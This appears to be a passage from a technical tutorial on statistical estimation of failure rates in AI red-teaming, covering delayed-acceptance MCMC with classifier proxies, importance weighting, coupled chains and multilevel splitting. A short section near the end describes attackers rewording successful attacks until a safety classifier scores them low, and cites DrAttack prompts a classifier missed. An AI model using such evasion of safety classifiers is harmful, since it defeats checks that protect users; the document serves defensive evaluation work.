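Each test divides out the score from the one before, so when we multiply the three ratios together, only f(y)/f(x) remains. The proof by Banterle and colleagues covers any number of tests, as long as each ratio is positive and turns upside down when x and y change places. (A harmless verdict gives a ratio of zero, but this causes no trouble because the chain never enters harmless inputs.)

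Each extra test can reject a good candidate. Banterle and colleagues show this by estimating a probability from 32 successes in 100 trials. When they divided the data into 10 parts and tested each part separately, the chain accepted 29% of candidates, compared with 9% for 100 parts. After 100,000 steps, the sample from the 100-part version still matched the correct distribution well, but successive states were highly correlated.

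Another option is to take several screening steps before each review, as Liu suggested. Lykkegaard and colleagues explain that each screening step is a complete Metropolis-Hastings step for π̂, so it is in detailed balance with π̂, as is a series of such steps. We can therefore treat the series as a single proposal. The Metropolis-Hastings ratio simplifies to r₂ for any proposal rule in detailed balance with π̂, so the correction stage needs no new formula.

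For example, a team could run 50 screening steps from the current failure, x, using only the proxy's scores, and then review the final input, y. If y is a failure, the chain moves there with probability min(1, g(x)/g(y)). The steps can pass through harmless inputs, because their scores are positive, so the series can reach failures that look quite different from x without anyone reviewing the inputs in between.

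### Proxies that depend on the current input

So far, each input has had a fixed score. Christen and Fox's algorithm also allows the approximation to change with the state of the chain. Fox and Christen, in *Computing Sample-Based Solutions to Inverse Problems*, illustrate this with a grid of 1,200 resistors, each either 2 or 3 ohms, whose values they infer from voltages measured at the boundary. They use a linear approximation around the current values to predict how the voltages would respond to a change in one resistor. The prediction is good near those values, but the approximation must be recomputed when the chain moves.

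A proxy for a language model could similarly use the gradient at the current prompt to predict how replacing a word would change the chance of failure. Cui, Fox and O'Sullivan (2018), in *Adaptive Approximation Error Models for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, found this kind of local approximation critical for efficiency in their work on underground reservoirs.

The correction stage then needs one more quantity. Write s(x,y) for the probability that y passes the screen when the chain is at x. The chance that the chain proposes y and sends it to the correction stage is q(y|x)s(x,y), so the Metropolis-Hastings ratio for the second test is

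r₂ = π(y) q(x|y) s(y,x) / [π(x) q(y|x) s(x,y)].

The new quantity is s(y,x), the probability that x would have passed the screen if the chain had been at y. With a fixed proxy, the program doesn't need to compute it separately, because the screening ratios in the two directions are reciprocals and the formula reduces to the earlier r₂. With a gradient, the predictions made at x and at y usually disagree, so the program has to take a second gradient at y, but only for candidates that pass the screen. Cui and colleagues add that the program never has to compute the overall probability of staying put, which would require an integral over all possible candidates.

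Suppose x and y are equally likely to fail and the proposal rule is reversible with respect to p(x). The gradient at x predicts that y is half as likely to fail as x, so a move from x to y passes the screen 50% of the time. The gradient at y predicts that x is 1.5 times as likely to fail as y, so a move from y to x always passes. The correction stage always accepts a move from x to y, because r₂ is 1/0.5 = 2, and accepts a move from y to x half the time, because r₂ is 0.5. The overall acceptance probability is therefore 50% in both directions.

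If the team used the fixed-proxy formula instead, the correction stage would accept moves from y to x with probability 1/1.5, or 67%, while moves from x to y would keep their overall probability of 50%. If x and y were the only states, the chain would spend 57% of its time at x and 43% at y.

The correction is very easy for some proxies of this kind. Suppose a candidate's chance of passing the screen equals its similarity to the current failure, on a scale from 0 to 1, and similarity is the same in both directions. Then s(x,y) equals s(y,x), and the chain should accept every confirmed failure, even though the same rule biases the sample when the proxy is fixed.

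Retraining the classifier as new verdicts arrive needs more care, because the proxy then depends on the chain's whole history. Sherlock, Golightly and Henderson (2015), in *Adaptive, delayed-acceptance MCMC for targets with expensive likelihoods*, build their proxy from exact values at nearby points the chain has already evaluated. They warn that an adaptive chain may miss its intended distribution if the updates are naive. Their own scheme mixes steps that use the changing proxy with steps from a fixed rule, and they prove that it is valid under certain conditions. A simpler solution is to retrain during a warm-up period, then freeze the classifier and discard the sample collected up to that point.

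### What the proof guarantees

The failure distribution is a stationary distribution of the chain for any fixed proxy that gives every possible input a positive score. This is true even if the proxy consistently scores harmless inputs above failures, or assigns scores at random, as long as each input keeps its score. If all the scores are equal, every candidate goes to review and the algorithm is ordinary Metropolis-Hastings. But if some scores are exactly zero, the chain may be unable to reach some failures.

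A real chain starts from whatever failure the team has found. To be sure that it approaches the failure distribution from there, we need two more conditions, which Lykkegaard and colleagues call aperiodicity and irreducibility. Aperiodicity means that the chain doesn't cycle through its states in a fixed rhythm, and a chain that sometimes stays where it is meets this condition. Irreducibility means that the chain can eventually get from any failure to any other.

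Irreducibility can fail in red-teaming even with an excellent proxy. If each proposal changes one word, and every one-word change to the current prompt makes it harmless, the chain can never leave that prompt. Sherlock and Lee mention the same danger for chains with a limited step size when the distribution has gaps. Occasionally proposing a fresh draw from p(x) makes every failure reachable, but a rare one may take far too long to reach.

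The proof doesn't limit how long this takes. Banterle and colleagues show that two tests in a row never accept a candidate more often than the single Metropolis-Hastings test would, so the screen can't help the chain make more progress per step. It can only reduce the computation each step needs. With a bad enough proxy, the chain may be so slow that the usual error bars are meaningless.

The guarantee also covers only the relative frequencies of failures. Every test uses a ratio such as π(y)/π(x), in which the failure rate, θ, cancels, so a target model that fails once in a thousand inputs could produce the same sample as one that fails once in a billion.

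## Can a corrected chain yield an unbiased failure rate?

A delayed-acceptance chain on the failure distribution can estimate what share of a model's failures involve each topic, for example 60% chemistry and 40% malware. It cannot estimate the failure rate, θ, because θ cancels from the chain's acceptance ratios.

The chain's own statistics, such as the share of proposals it accepts, do not estimate θ. If each proposal changes one word of a prompt that already causes a failure, perhaps 30% of the candidates will cause failures too. That figure reflects how closely failures cluster, not how common they are. The number of confirmed failures does not estimate θ either, because it also depends on how long the team ran the chain and which candidates passed the screen.

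If every proposal is a fresh draw from p(x) and the proxy scores every input the same, the acceptance rate equals θ on average, but this is plain sampling. If the scores differ, the two tests reject some failures, so the acceptance rate falls below θ by an unknown factor. The team could correct for this by weighting each confirmed failure by the inverse of its probability of being sent to review. But the estimate would then come from randomly screening fresh draws, so the chain would add nothing.

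### Weighting a chain that also visits harmless inputs

Since θ compares failures with everything else p(x) can produce, one solution is a chain that visits both. Suppose a score s(x) rises as the target model gets closer to failing. The chain can sample from the tilted distribution

q(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/T) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature, T, sets the strength of the tilt: a low temperature concentrates the chain on high scores, and a high one keeps it close to p(x). Wu and Hilton, whose sampler for language models works this way, note that this q(x) is the best possible trade-off between a high average score and staying near p(x), with T as the exchange rate.

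The importance weight p(x)/q(x) is Z · exp(−s(x)/T). We can compute the second factor, w(x) = exp(−s(x)/T), but we don't know Z. Averaging over q(x) gives

average of w(x)f(x) = θ/Z and average of w(x) = 1/Z.

Dividing the first average by the second removes Z, so a single chain can supply the whole estimate:

estimate = Σ w(x)f(x) / Σ w(x).

Statisticians call these self-normalised weights. The estimate is consistent, because both averages approach their true values as the chain gets longer. But it is not unbiased, even if every draw follows q(x) exactly, because the expected value of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expected values.

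The bias can be very large. Suppose θ is 0.001, and exp(s(x)/T) is 1,000 for every failure and 1 for every harmless input. Failures then make up about half of q(x). A thousand independent draws from q(x) contain about 500 failures with a weight of 0.001 each and 500 harmless inputs with a weight of 1 each, so the weighted estimate is about 0.5 ÷ 500.5, or 0.001. Its relative standard error is about 6%. Plain sampling would need about 250,000 reviews to match that precision.

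Halving the temperature raises exp(s(x)/T) to a million for failures, which then make up 99.9% of q(x). A thousand draws then contain one harmless input on average, and the denominator depends almost entirely on the harmless inputs. With one of them the estimate is about 0.1%, and with two it is about 0.05%. With none, which happens 37% of the time, the estimate is 100%. The average estimate is therefore about 37%, when the true rate is 0.1%. A real chain may do worse than independent draws, because it can stay among failures for a whole run.

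Ordinary inputs with very low scores cause a related problem. The tilted chain seldom visits them, but each one it does visit gets a huge weight. The weights have a finite variance only if exp(−s(x)/T) has a finite average under p(x). Suppose the scores are negative and their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5. The variance is then finite only if T is above 5, so lowering the temperature from 6 to 4 makes the usual error bars meaningless. With a finite set of possible inputs the variance is always finite, but it may be so large that this doesn't help. The team may see no sign of trouble in its sample, because the chain has not visited the inputs responsible.

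A team can avoid the ratio by estimating Z from a separate sample. Z is the average of exp(s(x)/T) under p(x), so if the score comes from the proxy, the team can score millions of fresh draws without reviewing any of them. It then reviews only inputs sampled from q(x), and multiplies its estimate of Z by their average of w(x)f(x). The product is unbiased if the two estimates are independent and each is unbiased. Z is easy to estimate this way if the tilt is mild, but the average of w(x)f(x) still has to come from a chain, so it is affected by where the chain starts.

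### Removing the effect of the starting point

The two-state chain from the earlier example spends 75% of its time in A in the long run, but if it starts in B, its average share of time in A is below 75% over any fixed number of steps. Discarding early steps reduces this start-up bias but does not fully remove it.

Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé (2017), in *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings*, remove it by running two chains, X and Y. Both follow the same rule from the same starting distribution, but X is one step ahead. Shared random numbers make the two chains likely to land on the same state, and once they meet they stay together. If h(x) is the quantity to average, the simplest version of their estimate is

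h(X₀) + [h(X₁) − h(Y₀)] + [h(X₂) − h(Y₁)] + …

The sum ends when the chains meet, because every later difference is zero. On its own, Y has the same distribution as X, so replacing each Y in the formula with the X of the same index doesn't change the average. Then h(X₀) cancels −h(X₀), h(X₁) cancels −h(X₁), and so on, which leaves only the long-run average.

In the two-state example, suppose h is 1 in A and 0 in B, and both chains start in B. At each step, both chains use the same new random number between 0 and 1. A chain in A stays there if the number is below 0.9, and a chain in B moves to A if the number is below 0.3. There is a 70% chance that X is still in B after its extra first step, in which case the chains have already met and the estimate is 0. Otherwise X is in A and Y is in B, and the estimate gains 1 for each step they spend apart. They have a 40% chance of meeting at each step,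 so they spend 2.5 steps apart on average. The average estimate is therefore 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, which is exactly the long-run average of h.

The 0.75 comes from averaging many independent runs. Each run gives 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the same method gives 1, 0, −1, −2 and so on for the share of time in B. Replacing the negative results with zero would bring back a bias, and Atchadé and Jacob (2024), in *Unbiased Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, note that there may be no general way to avoid negative values. They also warn against keeping only the runs that finish first, which all give 0 in the two-state example.

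Impossible values become rarer if the estimate starts at a later step and averages over many steps. Atchadé and Jacob suggest first running some pairs of chains to see how many steps they take to meet, then skipping the number of steps within which 99% of the pairs met and running each chain for ten times that long. The computation and variance can then come close to those of an ordinary chain. Delayed acceptance is fairly easy to couple if the proposals are fresh draws from p(x), because both chains can use the same candidate and the same random number in each test, and share one review.

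Coupling a chain on the failure distribution gives unbiased estimates of the proportions of different failures, but no estimate of θ. On the tilted distribution, coupling gives unbiased estimates of the averages of w(x)f(x) and w(x), but their ratio is still biased. Multiplying the coupled estimate of the first average by a separate unbiased estimate of Z gives an unbiased estimate of θ.

### Approaching failures in stages

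Splitting, also known as subset simulation, has no start-up bias to remove. Physicists introduced the idea in the 1950s to study how particles pass through materials, and engineers use it to estimate how likely an earthquake is to damage a building. It needs a severity score, S(x), and a series of rising thresholds, u₁, u₂ and so on, the last of which marks failure. The failure rate is then a product of larger probabilities:

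θ = Pr[S ≥ u₁] × Pr[S ≥ u₂, given S ≥ u₁] × Pr[S ≥ u₃, given S ≥ u₂] × …

Suppose reviewers grade each response from 0 to 10, and a grade of 9 or more counts as a failure. The team chooses 3, 5 and 7 as intermediate thresholds. It draws 1,000 inputs from p(x), and 100 of them reach grade 3. It runs a Markov chain for nine steps from each of these 100 inputs, rejecting any move to an input below grade 3. The chains and their starting points together give 1,000 inputs at grade 3 or above. The team then repeats the process with the inputs that reach grade 5, and again with those that reach grade 7.

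| Level | Inputs | New evaluations | Reach the next threshold | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Grade 3 or more | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Grade 5 or more | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Grade 7 or more | 1,000 | 900 | 400 | 0.4 |

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000, from 3,700 evaluations. Plain sampling with 3,700 evaluations would find 1.5 failures on average.

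Delayed acceptance can supply the moves within each level. At the second threshold, for example, the chain should sample from p(x) restricted to inputs with a grade of at least 5. The steps are the same as for the failure distribution, except that a candidate must have a grade of at least 5 rather than be a failure. Candidates that the proxy rejects need no review, so each level requires at most 900 new evaluations. *Accelerating sequential Monte Carlo with surrogate likelihoods* describes this use of delayed acceptance in sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move a population of samples through a series of distributions. Splitting is one of these methods.

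If the team fixes the thresholds, the proxy and the number of steps in advance, the estimate is exactly unbiased. For any group of inputs that reach grade 3, such as those about chemistry, the expected number among the first 1,000 draws is 1,000 times the group's probability under p(x). A move that leaves the level's distribution unchanged also leaves this expected number unchanged. After nine moves from each starting point, the level therefore contains ten times as many chemistry inputs on average, counting the starting points. The same happens at each later level, so the expected number of failures at the end is 1,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 × θ. Dividing the final count by a million therefore gives θ on average. In the example, the estimate is 400 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0004.

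In this version, the population size varies. If 120 inputs reach grade 3, the next level has 1,200. *Bayesian subset simulation* (Bect, Li and Vazquez, 2016) describes a version that keeps the size constant by picking at random among the inputs that pass each threshold. Its estimate is also unbiased when the thresholds are fixed.

The estimate is unbiased even if the chains mix poorly. If they reject every move, the method makes ten copies of each input that passes, and the final estimate is the share of failures among the first 1,000 draws. That share is unbiased, but at this failure rate it equals zero about two-thirds of the time. A poor proxy also makes the estimate noisier but doesn't change its average, as long as no input has a score of zero.

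Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, separate the variance into a part that would remain if every move produced an independent draw and a part that depends on how well the chains mix. In the example, the first part alone gives a relative standard error of about 17%. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, report that with well-chosen moves, the correlation between successive states makes the variance about four times as large. This would double the error to about 34%, compared with 82% for plain sampling.

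The advantage grows as failures become rarer. For a failure rate of one in a million and a relative error of 10%, Bect and colleagues calculate that splitting would need 29,700 evaluations instead of about 100 million, if the chains mix well and each move takes one evaluation. Beck and Zuev, who allow for correlation, estimate that splitting needs about 800 times fewer evaluations, which would be roughly 125,000.

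### Where the grades come from

These savings require grades between harmless and failing. If a review returns only yes or no, there can be no intermediate thresholds, so the product has a single factor, θ, and splitting becomes plain sampling. Engineers usually have a natural scale, such as how far a building sways, but a red team would have to construct one, perhaps from a detailed grading rubric or from the probability that the target model assigns to a harmful answer. Every failure must also pass all the intermediate thresholds, or the estimate will omit it.

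Using the proxy's score as the grade at early levels would save more reviews, but it can break this last condition. A failure that scores below the first threshold is lost, just as it would be with a gate. Elfverson, Scheichl and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Multilevel Subset Simulation with Selective Refinement*, addressed a similar problem in simulations of underground water flow. They used coarse simulations where possible, and used known error bounds to decide when a result was close enough to a threshold to need a finer simulation. At a relative error of 25%, this was more than 60 times as efficient as ordinary subset simulation. But a classifier usually has no guaranteed error bound.

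A safer way to use the proxy is to weight inputs instead of excluding them. The population can move first from p(x) to a distribution proportional to p(x)g(x), using the weights g(x), which requires no review. It can then move to the failure distribution with the weights f(x)/g(x). The failure rate is the product of the two average weights:

[average of g(x) under p(x)] × [average of f(x)/g(x) under the distribution proportional to p(x)g(x)] = θ.

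This works even if the verdict is only yes or no. *Accelerating sequential Monte Carlo with surrogate likelihoods* describes a similar schedule, which starts with only the approximation and adds the exact values later. A failure with a low score can still appear in the sample, and it has a large weight when it does, so it adds variance instead of bias.

### Choosing thresholds during the run

Teams often can't choose good thresholds in advance, because they don't know what grade the top 10% of inputs will reach. The usual solution is to set each threshold during the run so that a fixed share of the current population passes. Cérou and Guyader prove that this adaptive method is consistent under certain conditions. With a large population, it is as precise as the best fixed thresholds, and the only extra work is sorting the scores. But each threshold depends on the inputs it selects, so the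 proof of exact unbiasedness no longer applies.

*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that adaptive multilevel splitting gives exactly unbiased estimates when each replacement is an independent draw from the current level, however many inputs the algorithm replaces at a time. Markov chain moves don't meet that condition.

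*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves unbiasedness without it for random paths generated step by step. The algorithm copies a path up to the point where it first exceeds the threshold, then generates a new ending. Language models also write one token at a time, so the algorithm could suit estimating a failure rate over random responses if unfinished text can be scored. The proof does not cover delayed-acceptance moves that edit a finished prompt.

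Adaptive methods must also handle ties correctly, and ties are common when grades are whole numbers. Bréhier and colleagues tested faulty versions of their algorithm that removed a fixed number of the lowest-scoring paths at each step, even if other paths had the same score. For an event with a probability of 120 in a trillion, one faulty version gave an average estimate of 1.4 in a trillion, about 86 times too low. The correct algorithm removes every path at or below the threshold and adjusts the estimate for the number removed.

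A red team can avoid these complications by using a pilot run to choose the thresholds and train the proxy. It then freezes both and computes the estimate from a new run with fresh draws. The estimate is exactly unbiased, but the pilot requires additional reviews.

### Why an unbiased estimate usually comes out low

An estimator can be right on average but too low most of the time if a few very high results balance many low ones. Splitting is prone to this because it multiplies several noisy factors. Bréhier and colleagues describe a limiting case in which the logarithm of the estimate follows a normal distribution. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the estimate is below the true rate 84% of the time, and the median estimate is 14% of the true rate.

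They also simulated a particle that could cross between two valleys by either of two routes, and ran their algorithm six million times with each of three severity scores. When the score was the distance from the starting valley, the average estimated probability of the rarest crossing they tabulated was 6.2 in 100 billion, and leaving out the 1,000 highest estimates lowered it to 4.8. When the score was closeness to the destination, the average was 13 in 100 billion, and leaving out the 1,000 highest lowered it to 0.9, so one run in 6,000 supplied most of the average. With the poorer scores, few runs used one of the routes, but those that did gave much larger estimates.

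Error bars can mislead for the same reason. When Bréhier and colleagues used too few runs, the confidence intervals for different scores did not overlap, although all the estimators were unbiased. The intervals were too narrow because the rare high estimates had not yet appeared.

Coupled chains have the same weakness. Jacob and colleagues tested theirs on a distribution with two equal humps, starting the chains near one hump and letting them take only small steps. They estimated the share of the distribution beyond a certain point on that hump, and the true value was 42%. After 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval was 80% to 82%. Another 9,000 runs gave an interval from −35% to 160%, because in a few of those runs one chain jumped to the other hump before the two chains met.

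A target model might similarly have one kind of failure that the chains find easily and another that they seldom reach. Most runs would find only the first kind and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional run would find the second and give a very high one. The team can check for this by repeating the estimate with different proxies or severity scores. If the results disagree by more than their error bars, the team needs more runs, but agreement may only mean that every version missed the same failures. The team should also report the mean of all its runs. If it reports the median, or discards a surprisingly high run as an outlier, its estimate will tend to be too low.

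## Which errors in the proxy break the guarantee?

The correction stage removes the proxy's influence only if the scores are positive and fixed during the run. The chain is useful in practice only if the scores of different failures are also not too far apart. If the proxy overrates harmless inputs, the only effect is more reviews.

| Proxy error | Long-run sample | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
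| Harmless inputs score too high | Correct | More reviews |
| Some failures score lower than others, within a fixed limit | Correct | Slower chain |
| Some failures score ever closer to zero | Correct | Error bars may be meaningless |
| Some failures score exactly zero | Omits those failures | No run is long enough |
| A score changes between the two tests | Wrong proportions | A longer run does not help |
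| Retraining depends on where the chain is | May have wrong proportions | A longer run may not help |

### Scores of exactly zero

If a classifier returns only yes or no, and a team scores these as 1 and 0, a candidate that scores 0 can never pass the screen. A chain that starts at a flagged failure can then reach only other flagged failures. In the running example, the proxy flags 160 of the 200 failures among 100,000 inputs, so the chain would sample those 160 in the right proportions but never reach the other 40. The correction stage can't fix this, because it only acts on candidates that have passed the screen.

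Splitting with fixed thresholds behaves differently if its first inputs are unscreened draws from p(x), because some of them may be failures that score zero. The screening ratio divides by the current score, so the program needs a rule for these inputs. If it leaves them where they are, each level's distribution is unchanged, so the estimate is still unbiased.

But most runs will miss the hidden failures. In the earlier splitting example, the failure rate was 4 in 10,000 and each run began with 1,000 draws. Suppose the proxy gives a fifth of the failures a score of zero. About 92% of runs then start without any of these failures, and their estimates average 3.2 in 10,000. In the other runs, the method turns each hidden failure into 1,000 copies, which adds 10 in 10,000 to the estimate. The average over all runs is correct, but a team that runs it once will probably get an estimate that is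 too low.

If the team also screens the initial draws, no run can contain a hidden failure. The average estimate is then 3.2 in 10,000, the same as with a gate.

### Scores that fall too fast

A chain can also fail when every score is positive. Banterle and colleagues give an example in which the true distribution is normal with variance 1 and the proxy is normal with the same centre but a smaller variance. Each proposal is a random step from the current position.

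Suppose the proxy's variance is 0.5 and the chain is at 5, far from the centre at 0. A step out to 6 almost never passes the screen, because the proxy's value there is 60,000 times smaller than at 5. A step in to 4 always passes the screen, but the correction stage accepts it only 1.1% of the time, because the proxy greatly overstates how much more probable 4 is than 5. Ordinary Metropolis-Hastings would always accept that step. At 10, a step in to 9 succeeds about once in 13,000 attempts. The chain rarely gets that far out, but it can stay there for a very long time once it does.

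In a long run, an average over n steps has a standard error of about √(V/n), where V is the asymptotic variance. Sherlock and Lee prove that in this example the screen makes V infinite for some quantities that have a finite V without it. Running the chain four times as long is then no longer guaranteed to halve the error, and the usual error bars are meaningless. This problem does not occur if the proxy's variance is 1 or more.

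In red-teaming, the equivalent is a classifier whose scores on failures approach zero as the prompts get stranger. As with importance weights, V is finite if the set of possible prompts is finite and the chain can reach every failure, but V can still be far too large for any practical run.

Sherlock and Lee give three sets of conditions under which V stays finite with the screen if it was finite without it:

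- **Bounded error.** The proxy's value divided by the true value stays between two positive limits everywhere. This works for any proposal rule.
- **Local proposals and gradual error.** Proposals rarely go beyond some fixed distance, and the logarithm of the proxy's error changes by a limited amount over any given distance.
- **Local proposals and heavier tails.** The proxy falls off more slowly than the true distribution. The two distributions must also be continuous, and the proposal rule must not favour one direction too strongly over the other.

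The last two require local proposals. In Sherlock and Lee's counterexample, the true distribution is exponential with a mean of 1, and each proposal is an independent draw from it. Without a screen, the chain accepts every proposal and produces an independent sample. The screen uses a proxy that is also exponential but has a different mean. A chain that reaches 10 then stays there for about 2,100 steps on average if the proxy's mean is 0.5, and about 75 steps if it is 2, which gives the proxy the heavier tail. In both cases the time grows exponentially with distance from zero, and V is infinite for some quantities. If the proposals are random steps instead of independent draws, V stays finite whatever the proxy's mean.

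If a red team uses fresh draws from p(x), its proposals are independent, so it would need a limit on how low the classifier can score any failure. Small edits to the current prompt tolerate classifier errors that build up gradually, but they may never get from one cluster of failures to another.

Proposals that follow a gradient can also break the guarantee, because a steep slope can produce a very long step. Sherlock and Lee show that limiting the length of the gradient step restores the guarantee if the proxy has heavier tails than the true distribution.

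### Setting a minimum score

A team can enforce bounded error by replacing g(x) with ε whenever g(x) is below ε. The team does not need to know which failures the classifier misses, because the minimum applies to every input. If scores never exceed 1, every failure then scores between ε and 1.

The overall chance of accepting a move between two failures, which is the smaller score divided by the larger, is then at least ε. Without the screen, the chain would accept every such move, so the screen reduces acceptance by at most a factor of ε. Banterle and colleagues show what this means for the asymptotic variance:

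V with screen ≤ (1/ε − 1) × V₀ + (1/ε) × V without screen,

where V₀ is the variance of the quantity for a single draw from the failure distribution. When failures are rare and proposals are fresh draws, the chain moves slowly even without a screen, so the last term is much larger than the first. With ε = 0.01, the bound therefore allows the variance to be about 100 times as large for the same number of steps.

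A loss on this scale is possible in the running example. Suppose the 2,156 inputs that the proxy flags score 1, all others score 0.01, and each proposal is a fresh draw. Unflagged failures make up 0.04% of inputs, and each has a 1% chance of passing the screen when the chain is at a flagged failure. The chain therefore takes an average of 250,000 steps to move from a flagged failure to an unflagged one. It then spends 62,500 steps among unflagged failures, and nearly every candidate during those steps goes to review.

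| Minimum score | Steps per round trip | Reviews per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 312,500 | about 70,000 |
| 0.1 | 31,250 | about 9,000 |
| 1 (no screening) | 3,125 | 3,125 |

A round trip means going from flagged failures to unflagged ones and back. A team needs many round trips to estimate what share of failures the classifier misses, and the screen increases the number of reviews this takes. The screen is more useful for comparing different kinds of flagged failure. With a minimum score of 0.01, only about 3% of candidates need review while the chain is among flagged failures.

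Banterle and colleagues suggest clipping as another remedy. The program limits the screening ratio to between c and 1/c, and the correction stage divides by the clipped ratio. With c = 0.1, a candidate whose score is a thousandth of the current input's still has a 10% chance of review. Clipping works for any proxy because swapping x and y still turns the clipped ratio into its reciprocal. The acceptance probability is always at least c² times the ordinary one. For moves between failures, it is at least c, because the ordinary probability is 1. Clipping also handles scores of zero if the program sets the ratio to 1 when both scores are zero.

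*Accelerating sequential Monte Carlo with surrogate likelihoods* uses a version of this idea. It lets proposals bypass the proxy's test with low probability, to protect against a proxy whose tails are too light.

A third option is to flatten the scores, for example by taking their square roots. A score of 0.0001 then becomes 0.01, so a move between that failure and one scoring 1 becomes 100 times as likely. Banterle and colleagues show that if the proxy is a flattened version of the true distribution, the screen doesn't reduce acceptance. Flattening an inaccurate classifier's scores brings them closer together, but without that guarantee. A score of zero stays zero after taking the square root, but adding a small constant to every score makes it positive.

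### Scores that vary at random

A language model used as a judge may score the same input 0.1 one time and 0.9 another. This variation is harmless if the program handles the scores consistently, but scoring the candidate again between the two tests can bias the sample.

Suppose two failures, A and B, are equally likely, and each step proposes a move to the other. A always scores 0.5, while B scores 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The program draws one score for B in the screen and another in the correction stage, and keeps the second if the chain moves to B. The chain then spends 64% of its time at B instead of 50%, because the correction stage divides by a different number from the one used in the screen. If the program uses one draw in both stages and keeps it until the chain leaves B, the chain spends half its time at B.

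When the exact value is itself a random estimate, Sherlock and colleagues use the same solution, storing the estimate as part of the chain's state. Two other approaches are valid for a random proxy. The first scores each input once and reuses that score for the whole run, which turns the judge into a fixed proxy. The second draws new scores for the current input and the candidate at each step and uses the same pair in both tests. This works because the pair has the same distribution whichever input is the current one.

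If the judge sometimes returns zero and the program stores one score for the whole run, an unlucky draw would permanently hide a failure. The program should therefore apply a minimum to the score before storing it.

### A proxy that learns during the run

Retraining the classifier while the chain runs can bias the sample, even if each version of the classifier would give the correct distribution on its own.

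For example, suppose two failures, A and B, are equally likely, and the classifier has two versions. The first version gives A and B the same score, so the chain accepts every proposed move between them. The second gives one of them ten times the score of the other, so the chain accepts 10% of proposed moves in either direction. With either version used throughout the run, the chain would spend half its time at each failure. But suppose the retraining rule selects the first version whenever the chain is at A and the second whenever it is at B. The chain then leaves A after one step but takes ten steps on average to leave B, so it spends 91% of its time at B.

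The safest solution is still to freeze the proxy after a warm-up period. *Delayed acceptance sampling with Hamiltonian proposal subchains for random field materials inference* (Bérešová, Béreš and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study of water pressure in the rock around a tunnel. Several chains share one neural network, which is trained on all their exact results and then frozen. The standard theory of adaptive chains requires the changes to shrink over time and the chain not to become arbitrarily slow. Bérešová and colleagues state that a neural network trained during the run does not meet these conditions. Banterle and colleagues take the same precaution when ordering several tests, ranking them in an initial phase and then fixing the order.

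Freezing the proxy stops it from improving, which makes sampling less efficient. Sherlock and colleagues measured this loss on a predator-prey model using effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. With a fixed amount of computation, they obtained an effective sample size of 528 without a proxy, 1,829 with a proxy frozen at the start and 3,845 with one that kept learning. To keep the learning version valid, they mixed in steps from a fixed rule and made updates steadily less likely. The chance of an update after the i-th exact evaluation was 1/(1 + 0.0001i).

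*Air Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2018) proposes another approach, which allows updates only at set times that become further apart. *Almost sure convergence rates of adaptive increasingly rare Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2024) studies how fast averages from such chains converge. But rarer updates are not always enough. The 2018 paper gives a four-state example in which the chain never converges to its intended distribution, because the updates become rarer but not smaller.

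A more radical way to save reviews is to trust the proxy whenever it seems confident. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes methods that run the exact calculation only when the proxy's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. It notes that using the proxy to decide acceptance generally changes the distribution that the chain samples from. A red team that accepted without review every candidate scoring above 0.99 would add some harmless inputs to its sample of failures.

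### Attackers and shared blind spots

In red-teaming, unlike in many applications, an attacker may be trying to cause the proxy's errors. Someone who can query the classifier, or one like it, can keep rewording a successful attack until its score drops. The target model still fails on the reworded prompt, but if that prompt scores 0.0001 and the current failure scores 1, it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the screen. If p(x) represents real use, and real users include such attackers, these prompts may make up a large share of the failures.

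Low scores can also arise without an attacker. Suppose developers train the target model's refusals and the classifier on the same harmful prompts, none of which are in a certain language. The target model is then more likely to fail in that language, and the classifier is more likely to give those failures low scores. The classifier can therefore have high average accuracy on harmful prompts but still give low scores to the ones that make the target model fail.

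Using the classifier's raw score instead of its yes-or-no verdict can help. The DrAttack prompts that the *Reflex-Guard* classifier missed at its default threshold all scored at least 0.03. A chain that used the verdicts as scores of 1 and 0 would never reach these prompts, but with the raw scores, each would have at least a 3% chance of passing the screen, whatever the current failure's score. An attacker who searched directly against the classifier could probably push the scores lower, so there is also reason to set a minimum score.

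### Regions the chain never visits

Teams usually judge a chain by its acceptance rate and effective sample size. Both depend only on the moves the chain has tried and the states it has visited, so they contain no information about failures it has never encountered. In the example with scores of 1 and 0, a chain that can reach only 160 of the 200 failures behaves exactly as if the target model had no others. Its statistics even look unusually good, because all the failures it finds have the same score and the correction stage therefore accepts every one.

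A minimum score makes unflagged failures reachable, but a run may still be too short to find them. With a minimum of 0.01, a chain that starts at a flagged failure has a 67% chance of reaching no unflagged failures in 100,000 steps. By then it will have moved between flagged failures about 160 times, so it could easily seem to have explored enough.

Importance sampling has the same weakness. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this with a simple example. A number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a failure occurs if the number is very high or very low. The sampler draws from a normal distribution centred on the high failures and weights each draw to correct for the change in distribution.

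Suppose failures are numbers above 4 or below −3. The true failure rate is about 0.0014, and nearly all of it comes from numbers below −3. A sampler centred on 4 draws a number below −3 about once in 800 billion draws. With 10,000 draws, the estimated failure rate will almost certainly be about 0.00003, which is 44 times too low, with an estimated relative error of only about 2%. The estimator is unbiased because a draw below −3 would have an enormous weight, but no realistic run will include one.

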